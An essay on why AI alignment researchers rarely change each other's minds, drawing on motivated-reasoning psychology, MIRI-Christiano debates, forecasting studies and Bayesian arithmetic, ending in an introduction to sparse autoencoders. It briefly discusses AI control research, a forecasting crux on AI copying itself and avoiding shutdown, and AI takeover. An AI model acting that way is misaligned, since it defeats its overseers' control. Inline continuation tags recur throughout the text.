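After each refutation, an open-minded researcher thinks less of the work and doesn't become more confident in the remaining claims. A researcher who is certain the work is valuable has to become more confident in whatever the critic hasn't yet attacked. After two successful refutations, she is sure of a claim she would otherwise have given a one-in-five chance of being true.

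The pattern might also explain why researchers think well of one another's agendas. A researcher who falls back on the claim that her work is one component of a solution has a motive to believe in her colleagues' work, because her component is worth something only if others supply the rest. But a researcher who sincerely thinks alignment needs many partial methods would also think well of her colleagues' agendas.

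The amendment is hard to reconcile with Benson-Tilsen's model, which requires people to lose sight of a fact about AI, such as how capable it could become. If researchers readily admit the hard problems and only insist that their work still has some value, their view of AI isn't distorted, and they should be able to see the same problems in other people's plans. Wentworth allowed that his habits might account for the difference. He usually presents problems that won't strike the listener as weird, and he could imagine people assuming the problem away if someone explained, say, the dangers of an AI that improves itself internally. Benson-Tilsen said the amendment matched about half of his experience.

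Wentworth also has an answer to the claim that a piece of work could be one component of a solution. A component has to fit the whole, and it is hard to design one that fits when nobody knows the details of the whole. He thinks the researchers he talks to have done nothing to make sure their work would fit. But he usually ends the conversation well before making this point, because he expects people to take at most one big idea from a discussion. He therefore seldom finds out whether they would give up this fallback claim if he argued against it.

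Benson-Tilsen took the fallback claims more seriously. He takes them to mean that streetlighting is a good way to run large scientific projects before a field has settled on its basic ideas, and he somewhat agrees. But he thinks alignment is an exception because it has a harsh deadline and requires understanding aspects of minds that nobody has yet conceived of. He says people's distorted perceptions keep them from seeing the second reason.

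### Flinching to protect something true

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), had proposed a kinder account of flinching. *Bucket Errors*, a reference entry, traces the term "bucket error" to her December 2016 post. Her example is a child who wants to be a writer and shows her teacher a story in which she has misspelt "ocean". When the teacher points this out, the child denies it, bursts into tears and hides in a closet, insisting that she can be a writer. She has put her spelling and her future into one mental bucket, so she can't admit the mistake without giving up the ambition.

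A commenter on the post restated this in logical terms. The child believes that X implies Y, where X is "I misspelt a word" and Y is "I can't be a writer". The teacher tells her that X is true. Y is false, but it seems unbearable, and the child denies X because she doesn't notice that the implication is wrong. For an alignment researcher, X might be "my present work is useless" and Y "I should give up on making AI safe". This implication is also wrong, because the researcher could move to other work. If she can't see that, denying X at least keeps her from leaving a field where she might still do some good.

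Salamon thinks many flinches, perhaps most, work like this. One of her examples is a start-up founder who is afraid to notice a flaw in her start-up because she might then be unable to put her full effort into it. Another is from 2008, when Salamon was trying to save money and caught herself hurrying to buy a pizza before she could think about the cost. She promised herself she could have the pizza if she still wanted it after thinking, and her reluctance to think disappeared at once. She used to treat flinches as moral failings and grit her teeth. Now she asks what would be bad about learning the unwelcome fact, then reminds herself which decisions that fact does not force.

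Salamon also anticipated Benson-Tilsen's claim that the damage spreads. She compared rationalisation to a bad repair in a computer program. The programmer knows that an input of 0 should give 7, sees that it gives 5, and is tempted to make the program add 2. This change corrects that answer but may make others wrong.

Wentworth wants people who don't flinch from unwelcome facts, while Salamon would make those facts easier to admit. If she is right about researchers, those with secure funding and another project to move to should find it easier to accept that their present agenda has failed. A funder could test this by guaranteeing some grant holders an extra year's salary whatever they conclude about their own work, then comparing their conclusions with those of other grant holders. So far the support for her view is anecdotal. The *Bucket Errors* chapter of CFAR's handbook says that the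 idea came from CFAR's staff and has no formal research behind it, though it resonated with most of the people who took CFAR's courses.

Flores (2025) defends a related kind of resistance in *Identity-Protective Reasoning*, arguing that people's reluctance to revise beliefs tied to an important part of their identity can help them resist a dominant ideology. These people are protecting themselves from the society around them, whereas Salamon's child protects herself from her own mistaken inference. Flores's argument is about identities such as gender and politics, and applying it to scientific schools is a stretch. If it did apply, the small group of theorists would have a better excuse for resisting criticism than the experimental majority would.

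### What people do with unwelcome arguments

Laboratory psychology supports the milder claim, that people test arguments more harshly when they dislike the conclusion. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews a large body of research and proposes that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a justification that would convince a neutral observer. They search their memory for supporting beliefs and may construct new ones. For example, someone who wants to do well at university may recall more past successes than failures and form a theory about why their personality suits academic work. People feel objective when they do this because they don't notice that a different wish would have led them to search for different beliefs.

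The theory about personality is a small case of clamping, since the person adjusts one belief to support another. But the adjusted belief is about the same matter as the wish. Benson-Tilsen needs evidence that adjusting the belief also distorts the person's view of something unrelated, and the research Kunda describes doesn't show this.

She also argues that people believe what they want only as far as they can construct a reasonable case for it, and that they often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong. This supports those who say that good arguments should persuade. In alignment, however, this limit may be weak, because when nobody can test a method on the systems it is meant for, a capable researcher can nearly always build a respectable case for continuing.

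Peter Ditto and David Lopez published the best-known experiments on unwelcome evidence in 1992. *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, in Decision Science News, describes one in which people believed they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a test strip and waited for the result. Those who got bad news took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it. In another experiment, people judged a student from a stack of cards. According to a summary by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, which Decision Science News quotes, those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept turning cards over in the hope of finding something nice to say.

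According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask whether they *can* believe a claim they like, but whether they *must* believe one they dislike. The first standard is easier to meet, because some evidence exists for almost anything. A researcher might apply it to a defence of her agenda, apply the second to Soares's sharp left turn argument, and feel that she had examined both.

Edwards and Smith (1996) studied how people evaluate arguments, which is closer to a dispute about research than the examples of illness and likeable students. They wrote that psychologists by then widely accepted that people scrutinise arguments against their existing beliefs more than arguments for them, and they set out to specify how this happens. But their subject was prior belief, and a person can hold a prior belief without wanting it to be true. Someone with good reasons for thinking that interpretability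 works *should* look hard at an argument that it can't, just as an engineer should look hard at a reading that contradicts a thousand earlier ones.

Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s had raised this difficulty against nearly all the research on motivated reasoning. People might draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions plausible. The confinement example has the same ambiguity. Someone with excellent evidence that confinement works would also, rightly, lower their estimate of C and raise their estimate of staged release. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from those two estimates whether the person has been wishful. We would have to look at how their belief in confinement responds to evidence against it.

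Kunda's review also covers ways to reduce such errors. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, people who expected to have to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and were slower to blame someone's character for what the situation had forced on them. This worked only if they were told before they saw the information. Telling them afterwards made no difference, even if they had not yet given a judgement. If the same holds for researchers, asking someone to defend an agenda after five years of work on it won't correct how they took in the evidence. Accountability can also backfire. In a later experiment by Tetlock and a colleague, people who expected to justify themselves thought harder about irrelevant details and let those details sway their predictions more.

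### Do wishes change what people see?

The evidence for motivated perception itself comes mostly from experiments with pictures, but the idea goes back at least to a study of a football game between Dartmouth and Princeton. Students from the two universities watched the same game, and each side reported seeing more fouls by the other. The pattern is easy to recognise in disputes between schools of research, but the study doesn't show whether the students saw different fouls or only reported different numbers.

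*Motivation biases behavior but not perception* (Wolf, Lappe and Riddell, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment that Emily Balcetis and David Dunning published in 2006. Participants learned that they would get a pleasant or an unpleasant food depending on whether they saw farm animals or sea creatures. The crucial picture could be read as either a seal or a donkey, and most participants reported the animal that would get them the pleasant food.

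They could have had reasons to say so regardless of what they saw. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl criticized such findings in general in a 2016 paper whose title states that cognition does not affect perception. Wolf and colleagues cite it among several works that attribute the reported effects to flawed methods and to demand characteristics, meaning that participants guess what the experimenter hopes to find and respond accordingly.

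In 2019, Yuan Chang Leong and three colleagues tried to separate what people see from what they report. They scanned the brains of 30 people who looked at blends of a face and a scene and judged which was stronger. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct judgement. Before each picture, a supposed teammate or opponent bet on what it would show, and the participant won or lost 40 cents depending on the bet. The actual picture decided the bet, regardless of the participant's answer, so a false report could only lose money. Participants still leaned toward the answer they wanted, and those with the strongest bias earned the least. A second group of 28 people, tested outside the scanner, behaved the same way.

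When an opponent bet on a scene, people leaned toward the face, so they weren't merely repeating the word they had just read.

To find where the bias came from, Leong's group used a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds. A person can start closer to one threshold and so need less evidence for that answer, which the group counted as biased reporting. Evidence can also build up faster for one answer, which they counted as biased seeing. The two biases affect response times differently. The model with both biases fitted best, scoring 12,535 on a measure where lower is better. The score was 12,546 with only biased seeing, 12,619 with only biased reporting, and 12,735 with neither, so most of the improvement came from what the group called biased seeing.

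Their brain data gave similar results. They trained a program to tell from activity in the visual areas whether a person was looking at a face or a scene, and its guesses leaned toward what the person wanted to see. The overall effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it appeared only in the half of the participants whose answers were more biased.

Wolf and colleagues dispute this interpretation. A tendency to give the wanted answer could grow during a trial, and the statistical model would then count it as faster gathering of evidence. Leong's group had acknowledged this possibility, which is why they also used the scanner. Wolf and colleagues reply that activity in the relevant brain areas can also change with where people look and with the need to report an answer.

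For their own test, the researchers used eye movements to measure perception without relying on what people said. They had 20 participants follow two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and say which was faster. Eye movements closely track perceived speed, and without special rewards they matched the answers closely (a correlation of 0.95). The researchers then paid 10 cents for correctly naming one dot as faster and 1 cent for correctly naming the other. The answers shifted strongly toward the 10-cent dot, by 1.75 on the researchers' measure, while the eye movements shifted by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

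This counts against motivated perception, though less than it might seem to. With only 20 people, the result can't rule out a real shift in the eyes about half as large as the shift in the answers. The payments also rewarded biased answers. People would earn most, on average, by naming the dot with the higher payment unless they were about 91 percent sure the other was faster, so sensible betting could bias their answers without any wishful thinking. Leong's participants, by contrast, could only lose money by letting a preference sway their answers, so sensible betting can't explain their bias.

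Wolf and colleagues' second explanation for cases like that is that people look in different places. In one of their experiments, 60 people searched for faint digits at two locations, one of which usually held the more valuable digits. They appeared to see slightly better at the valuable location, but they had also aimed their eyes closer to it, and the difference vanished once the researchers allowed for this. In another experiment, 16 people viewed ambiguous pictures freely, and their gaze typically shifted about a third of a second before they reported that the picture had changed. When the researchers told 24 people where to look, this swayed what they saw. People looking between the eyes of the face in a blended picture judged face and house equally strong when the face made up 43 percent of the blend, compared with 49 percent when they looked at a feature of the house.

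The explanation is plausible, but Wolf and colleagues assembled it from separate experiments. They showed that rewards move the eyes in a search for digits, and that moving the eyes changes what people see in ambiguous pictures. They did not reward people for one reading of an ambiguous picture and then track both their eye movements and what they saw. Looking at a chosen spot also had no significant effect on what people saw in the seal and donkey figure, which Balcetis and Dunning had made famous.

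Other recent work has not settled the matter. In 2021, Leong and colleagues found the same bias in another 38 people, and it was stronger when people's pupils were wider, a sign of arousal. In 2025, Leong and two co-authors reported that desirability also biases perceptual decisions when the outcomes are unpleasant. The same year, Riddell, Wolf and Lappe concluded from a study of crowds that motivation affects how people respond to crowds but not how they perceive them. Each group keeps finding what it found before. This may be because the groups use different methods, but it resembles the situation in the 2024 thread.

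If Wolf and colleagues are right, motivation changes "where we look, and what we say". For alignment, this would support Wentworth's account more than Benson-Tilsen's, because Carol's flinch in *The Field of AI Alignment* is a way of looking elsewhere. Someone who only looks elsewhere can still see the problem when another person shows it to her, whereas someone with warped perception could look straight at it and miss it. A critic would then do best to go through one argument in detail with a researcher. All this assumes that a view of a research agenda, formed over years and discussed with colleagues, resembles a glance at a blurred picture, which nobody has shown.

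### The experiment that is missing

There is therefore good evidence that people test unwelcome arguments more harshly, and mixed evidence on whether wishes alter what they see. None of these experiments tests the step that would solve the puzzle from the thread, which is whether having a stake in one plan makes people worse at spotting a flaw in a different plan that they have no reason to protect.

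In such an experiment, researchers could give half of the participants a reason to want plan A to succeed, perhaps by having them develop it and offering a prize if judges adopt it. The other half would develop an unrelated plan B. Everyone would then read the same evidence for a fact that would make both plan A and plan C fail, where plan C is new to both groups. If Benson-Tilsen is right, the plan A group should rate C as safer than the plan B group does, but should be no worse at finding a flaw in C that is unrelated to A. A general tendency to judge other people's plans harshly or generously would affect how participants judged both kinds of flaw, so the comparison would distinguish it from clamping.

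### A model that fits everyone

Without such tests, the model is open to the same objection as the story of Carol, because a critic can blame any rejection of his argument on clamping. Wentworth's amendment makes this worse, since almost any defence of a research agenda amounts to saying that it has some value.

The objection is right about how people are likely to use the model in conversation. Suppose a researcher who clamps rejects a given argument 95 percent of the time, and one who doesn't clamp, but honestly finds the argument weak, rejects it 90 percent of the time. If a critic starts out thinking the two are equally likely, a rejection should raise the critic's estimate that the researcher is clamping only from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

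Benson-Tilsen can reply that his version does rule some things out. It implies that a person's blind spots follow a pattern, so a critic could write down in advance which flaws a believer in confinement will miss and which she will see. If she misses both kinds equally, or neither, he is wrong about her. That is fair, but in the thread he only gives examples after the fact and makes no predictions.

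Even a correct diagnosis of a researcher's bias would not settle whether the research agenda is useless. A researcher may believe in debate between AI systems for terrible reasons, and debate may still work. In a review of bias in how people interpret and use research, MacCoun (1998) cites the sociologist Robert Merton's norm of universalism, which requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of who made it.

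Critics have agendas too, and guarding one belief can shift their other beliefs in the same way. Suppose a theorist is certain that the field needs her kind of theory, and that the probability of this being true is 0.9 if AI can become vastly superhuman and 0.2 if it can't. Starting from the same 0.6 for C, her certainty raises the probability of C to 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87. Staged release, which the fair-minded person gave a 42 percent chance of being safe, now has about a 20 percent chance in her view. She too has learned nothing about staged release, and she may well wonder why its supporters can't see its flaws.

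A critic might answer that the two sides don't face equal temptation, since companies pay for prosaic work and few people pay for theory. That is a reason to suspect more bias on the prosaic side. But a theorist who has given up money and companionship for an unpopular agenda also has a strong motive to believe it is right, and no one has measured which motive is stronger.

A better reply is to look at what the critics concede. Benson-Tilsen thinks the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by collective streetlighting, even if all its computers disappeared, so he does not take it as fixed that the field's work is worthless. He objects that this would take a really long time. To defend that objection, he has to argue about how long the work will take and when dangerous AI will arrive, which he can do without mentioning anyone's psychology.

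## Years of debate between researchers who think each other's agendas hopeless

MIRI and Paul Christiano have disagreed for about a decade over how hard alignment is and how much time is left to solve it. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, and returned to run it in 2026.

In 2016 Paul Christiano wrote that people might build human-level AI from large neural networks, trained partly by reward, without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought such AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, which made MIRI's search for new ideas look like a detour. His plan was to combine many copies of a weak but trusted AI into a more capable system, train a new AI to imitate that system, and repeat. Yudkowsky doubted that the imitation would be exact enough to preserve the good behaviour, or that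 a system built from safe parts would be safe. But he and his colleagues did not accuse Christiano of streetlighting, which means choosing problems because they are easy to work on rather than because they matter. One commenter wrote in 2021 that everyone agreed Christiano was trying to solve foundational problems.

### About 200 hours of argument

In 2014 Nate Soares half hoped that people could settle such disputes by staying in a room until they agreed. By about 2017 he had given up on this. In 2022 he estimated that he had spent about 100 hours trying with Christiano, 40 with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead, 20 with Holden Karnofsky and 15 with Tom Davidson. All but Christiano worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Soares said these were guesses, and that the figure for Christiano could be anywhere from 50 to 200 hours.

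He had tried plain argument, discussions with a facilitator, slow written exchanges and live written debate. None noticeably sped up the resolution of old disagreements. He granted that someone more skilful might have done better, but he had seen no promising results from others who tried. If he could not converge much with Christiano, who had worked with MIRI's researchers and tried hard to understand them, he saw little point in spending another hour on someone who knew MIRI's views less well.

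Soares still thinks arguments are useful because they help people refine their own beliefs, expose weak points and sometimes cause small shifts that may add up. People regularly tell him that he has convinced them of something, but their views rarely started as far from his as Christiano's did, and he could not recall convincing anyone he had set out to convince. He concluded that an argument written for a particular opponent will probably fail to persuade that opponent but may persuade bystanders.

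A survey at one of his own talks gives this some support. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience at Harvard how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies went largely unimpeded. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The 89 people who answered both before and after included one who had never heard the arguments. The other 88 divided as follows:

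| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Unchanged | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so prior agreement with Soares alone does not explain why the experts didn't change theirs. They may have been entrenched, but they had probably also heard most of the arguments before, and people have no reason to change their estimates again for an argument they have already taken into account. The newcomers' change is also hard to interpret, because they knew the fewest replies and may have felt some pressure to agree after an evening with the speaker. There were only ten experts, and nobody asked the audience again a month later.

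Soares thinks he is right, so he assumes that Christiano is making a mistake somewhere, but he accepts that Christiano should at least consider whether Soares is the one who is mistaken. One commenter on Soares's account wrote that MIRI would throw a party and close if someone gave a good enough reason to expect AGI to have human-friendly values by default. Another commenter doubted this, since less capable AI systems might still kill everyone first. So even people who broadly shared MIRI's worries disagreed about which of its beliefs a critic would have to refute.

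### What publishing the debates changed

In late 2021 MIRI began publishing long conversations about its views, many of them between Yudkowsky and people who disagreed with him. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, responded to an early one by complaining that almost nobody outside MIRI's core thought prosaic alignment was impossible, and that nobody had ever given a good argument that it was. He compared MIRI to founders of cancer research who had somehow decided that studying cells could never lead to a cure.

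Another commenter changed the analogy so that Yudkowsky is worried about ageing, and people keep agreeing with him and then proposing radiotherapy for cancer. The two sides could agree about what radiotherapy does and still disagree about whether it helps with what will kill the patient. Shimi was unconvinced because he thought people mainly disagreed about how powerful the prosaic methods were.

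Others pointed out that Yudkowsky expected prosaic alignment to fail but had not called it impossible. He expected this partly because the problem is hard and partly because people are bad at handling such problems. This clarified his position, since someone could think a prosaic method might work in principle and still expect nobody to get it working in time.

The clarification did not produce agreement. Shimi said that he wanted to listen to Yudkowsky with an open mind, but that this was harder when Yudkowsky wrote that everyone else in alignment was faking it and gave few details. When Soares published his account the following year, he still knew of no promising attempt to bridge the old divisions.

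Conjecture, an AI safety company, also held a series of discussions with people from other organisations, and Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour debated Christiano in writing in December 2022. Alfour was pessimistic because he saw a race to build AGI, thought alignment was hard in ways people handle badly, and expected them to have little time to improve.

### The same dispute in June 2026

In *PSA*, posted on LessWrong in June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett wrote that almost nobody was directly working on how to align superintelligent AI. They had met someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community did this. They listed only ARC, a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered people at universities or working alone. They counted most other safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, as indirect help. They said they were not calling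 this a mistake, and later described their original title as unnecessarily provocative.

The fullest objection appears to be Christiano's, since a commenter further down the same thread who also defends ARC quotes Christiano's 2016 essay as his own. He counted a few hundred people doing direct alignment work, and he expected many lessons from current models to remain important for more powerful ones. He wrote that he had spent a lot of time with this community and found "the standard arguments unpersuasive". He thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental work doesn't help.

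This is hard to explain as a researcher protecting his own agenda. ARC is one of the few organisations that Nguyen and Barnett *did* count, and Christiano thinks that machine-learning researchers and policymakers underrate foundational work like ARC's. If he persuaded people that prosaic work was hopeless, ARC would presumably gain recruits and money. He does have a stake in prosaic work, since much of it builds on training from human feedback, which he helped to develop. But the simplest explanation is that he understood the critics' case and thought it was wrong.

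Part of the argument was about the word "alignment". One commenter asked why ARC's ambitious kind of interpretability counted as alignment when work that builds on current interpretability did not. Another distinguished methods that should work for an AI of any capability from methods for the first superintelligent systems. The second kind might be much easier to find, and might be enough if those systems had time to work out how to align their successors. Many researchers whom *PSA* leaves out could say they are working toward the second kind, and a critic would then have to show that the first systems would fail to align their successors.

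Other commenters debated whether new sciences usually begin with theory or with trial and error. They discussed relativity and early nuclear reactors, and ended up disputing how much of a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar comes from its shape. One person argued that such precedents might not settle the matter, because testing a method on a superintelligent AI requires building it first, and if the method fails everybody may die. He therefore preferred theoretical work, even though it probably wouldn't succeed. The usual reply is that results from experiments on weaker systems will carry over, but the two sides already disagreed about that.

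When he returned to ARC later in 2026, Christiano estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman, and about a 10 percent chance that ARC would reach its most ambitious goals in time. He also said that in 2016 he had given too little weight to scientific understanding of AI systems compared with new methods, and that work on such understanding should now make up the large majority of alignment work. His views had moved toward experiment and away from MIRI over the decade, but he did not attribute the change to any critic's argument.

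A commenter told Christiano that they didn't understand his figures, and asked how present methods could have a 70 to 80 percent chance of lasting if present systems are already misaligned. Christiano explained that by "break down" he meant that nobody can get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. That cleared up most of the confusion within a few messages. The commenter then objected that no technique in use had a chance of working on much more capable systems. Christiano answered that he surely thought some of them more likely to help than the commenter did, but that it didn't seem worth arguing about there, and the commenter dropped the matter.

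### Critics who read the paper

The commenter in the 2024 thread said researchers were receptive to detailed criticism, but he was describing smaller changes than Soares had hoped for. In the conversations he had seen succeed, the critic also gave evidence that the project was likely to face the conditions under which it would fail.

The commenter's report and Soares's can both be true. Soares wanted leading figures to give up a view of the whole problem that they had held for years, while the commenter had seen people adjust a project. A researcher can adjust a project without deciding that the first ten years of a career were wasted. Shimi's irritation in 2021 also fits the commenter's account, since he asked for details and felt he had received an insult.

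The commenter had complained that critics rarely discuss such details, but he made an exception for a critique of AI control that Wentworth had recently written. Control research looks for ways to stop an AI from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. The commenter called the critique a big step in the right direction, though researchers at Redwood Research, where much control research happens, had found problems with it.

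Wentworth answered that he expected basically nobody to do anything useful as a result. He could imagine changing about one big piece of his own picture of the problem and arriving at something like Yudkowsky's view, or Christiano's. But when he read work on control, it felt to him as if there was no picture at all, only words that people matched to other words. He didn't think a detailed critique could fix that, so he mostly writes for people who already sense that something is wrong with such an agenda, and tries to give them better ways to think about it.

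This is a reasonable way to recruit allies, but it gives critics little evidence that they are right. Readers who already distrust an agenda are likely to accept an argument against it even if the argument is bad. If they would accept a sound argument 80 percent of the time and an unsound one 60 percent of the time, their agreement should raise a critic's confidence that the argument is sound from 50 percent to only 57 percent.

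The commenter replied that control was a badly chosen test, because its researchers openly say they are not aiming at the hard parts. He suggested detailed critiques of work that claims more, including debate, particular approaches to interpretability, and research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. He also objected to measuring success by what Wentworth finds useful. He wanted perhaps half a dozen theorists to argue about the details of such agendas, so that their researchers could respond to the combined criticism.

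### Eight weeks with measured beliefs

Nobody recorded what the participants in these debates believed before and after. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project that kept such a record. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, or to design a test that both sides accept. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the other two were specialists.

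For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The institute asked them about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and about several other outcomes.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
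| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap narrowed by about 5 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. Argument was only part of the reason, since three of the six concerned participants whose estimates fell said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

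Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, both during the project and in follow-up surveys, so they seem to have understood the objections they rejected. Their wishes may still have affected how they weighed those objections. But most of the sceptics were forecasters with no alignment agenda to protect, and 80 hours of work moved their median forecast by 0.02 percentage points, so people can evidently resist an argument very firmly even when their careers don't depend on its being wrong.

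The institute also asked both groups to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. It wanted questions that would mostly be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar AI-testing organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent.

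One of its worked examples helps to explain why even good cruxes usually change people's estimates so little. A concerned person starts with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some reassuring event will happen. If it happens, the person's estimate falls to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates still average 25 percent. The event would change the estimate a lot, but it probably won't happen, in which case the estimate rises by less than five points.

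The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about progress in alignment. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, and tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. An argument like Soares's for a sharp left turn has many steps and few demonstrations to support it, so it would probably fail to persuade the sceptics even if it were sound.

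Both groups found one social question highly informative: whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The institute thought this was probably because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only for good reasons. Waiting for those peers is sensible for each person, but it can slow a whole group's response to a good argument. If alignment researchers also wait for one another, such an argument may persuade hardly anyone until it has persuaded someone they trust.

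*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and longer effort with a similar result. Specialists and superforecasters in a tournament discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) describes a method for extracting the main arguments of AI optimists and pessimists from podcast interviews and identifying where they differ. It concludes, much as the earlier adversarial collaboration did, that people disagree more about causes and forecasts than about morals. The method is meant to help observers understand a debate rather than to reconcile the participants, which is close to the use Soares found for arguments. Most of the institute's forecasting questions will be settled only in 2030. The results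 will show which group better predicted the near future of AI, but people will still have to decide how much weight to give them when judging forecasts for 2100.

### What a failed attempt at persuasion proves

The commenter who challenged Wentworth in 2024 to convince his friends that their favourite agendas were doomed was fairly sure that Wentworth would fail. Bayes' rule gives the weight that such a failure deserves. Suppose an observer thinks that an agenda has a 50 percent chance of being doomed. If it isn't doomed, critics have no sound argument against it, and an attempt to persuade the people who hold it fails 99 percent of the time. If it is doomed, a sound argument exists, but the holders may resist it anyway. Call the chance that they resist *r*. After a failed attempt, the probability that the agenda is doomed is

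0.5*r* / (0.5*r* + 0.5 × 0.99) = *r* / (*r* + 0.99).

| How often holders of a doomed agenda resist | Chance it is doomed after a failed attempt | Chance it is doomed after a successful one |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 48% | 91% |
| 66% | 40% | 97% |
| 30% | 23% | 99% |

If holders resist 90 percent of the time, the observer should have expected failure either way, so it is barely evidence at all. If they resist only 30 percent of the time, failure is evidence in the agenda's favor. The commenter's challenge was therefore fair only if his friends were reasonably open to being convinced, and Wentworth denied that they were. Success would be strong evidence against the agenda in every row but the first, though only because the example assumes that bad arguments almost never win.

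Nobody has measured *r* for alignment researchers. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) provides a rough comparison. Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the social sciences. About 34 percent said they had updated their views, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. If only the first group counts as persuaded, *r* is about 66 percent and a failed attempt lowers the estimate to 40 percent. If the complicated cases count too, *r* is 24 percent and the estimate falls to about 20 percent.

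The true figure for alignment is probably higher than either. These scholars had agreed to work with an opponent, and all came from projects that finished or nearly did. Isch and colleagues heard from nobody who had dropped out of a collaboration. Most of the projects also produced new data, which alignment researchers often cannot get. Updating is also a much smaller change than giving up an agenda. One scholar said of people's minds that "They just open them a little wider," and the scholars rarely abandoned their original theories.

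How the critic argues also matters. Suppose researchers with a doomed agenda resist 90 percent of the time when a critic repeats a general worry, but 30 percent of the time when the critic has read their work and discusses it in detail. An observer would then learn far more from a detailed critique that failed to persuade them than from a general one that failed. A critic who makes no attempt learns nothing from the fact that nobody was persuaded. If the commenter is right about how receptive researchers are, critics like Wentworth are neglecting the attempts that would best test their own view.

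Many failures are stronger evidence than one, but perhaps not much stronger. If *r* is 90 percent and a critic fails to persuade five researchers independently, the estimate drops from 50 to 38 percent, and after ten failures to 28 percent. But researchers in one field read the same replies and take cues from one another, and they may all have heard the same poor explanation. In that case, the later failures were nearly certain after the first.

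The challenge was also about friends who liked agendas that weren't their own. They have less to lose, so they should resist less, and a failure to persuade them should count more heavily in an agenda's favour. This inference has limits, though, because most of the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics had no agenda at stake and still hardly changed their views.

All of this applies to an observer who cannot judge the arguments directly. A commenter on Soares's account thought that someone who has studied the opponents' arguments and found them weak can more or less ignore the opponents' continued disagreement. That holds as long as the person's judgment is reliable. But Soares and Christiano have each studied the other's case for years and found it weak, so at least one of them has misjudged the other's case.

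The same arithmetic applies to defenders of prosaic work. Christiano has not persuaded Soares that such work is promising, but an observer who thinks Soares is very hard to persuade should learn almost nothing from that.

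## Interpretability: an agenda attacked by argument in 2023 and revised after experiments in 2025

In the 2024 thread, even Wentworth conceded that interpretability, which looks for the computations behind a neural network's answers, might be on track if it had about ten times as much time. Another critic had argued in 2023 that nearly every reason for pursuing it was bad, and some of his claims were specific enough for later experiments to provide evidence for or against them.

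### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list at every layer of the network. Researchers can record all the activations, and can also alter them and watch what the model does next. This gives them far more control than a brain scanner gives a neuroscientist.

The lists are hard to read because a single position, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction (a combination of neurons) instead of its own neuron.

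Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three features, and their directions lie 120 degrees apart:

- French text: (1, 0)
- legal text: (−0.5, 0.87)
- poetry: (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how strongly a feature is present, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. For the activation (−0.5, 0.87), this gives 1 for legal text and −0.5 for each of the others. If negative results count as zero, only legal text remains. But a French legal poem would activate all three features equally, and their directions add up to (0, 0), the same activation as for text with none of the features. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

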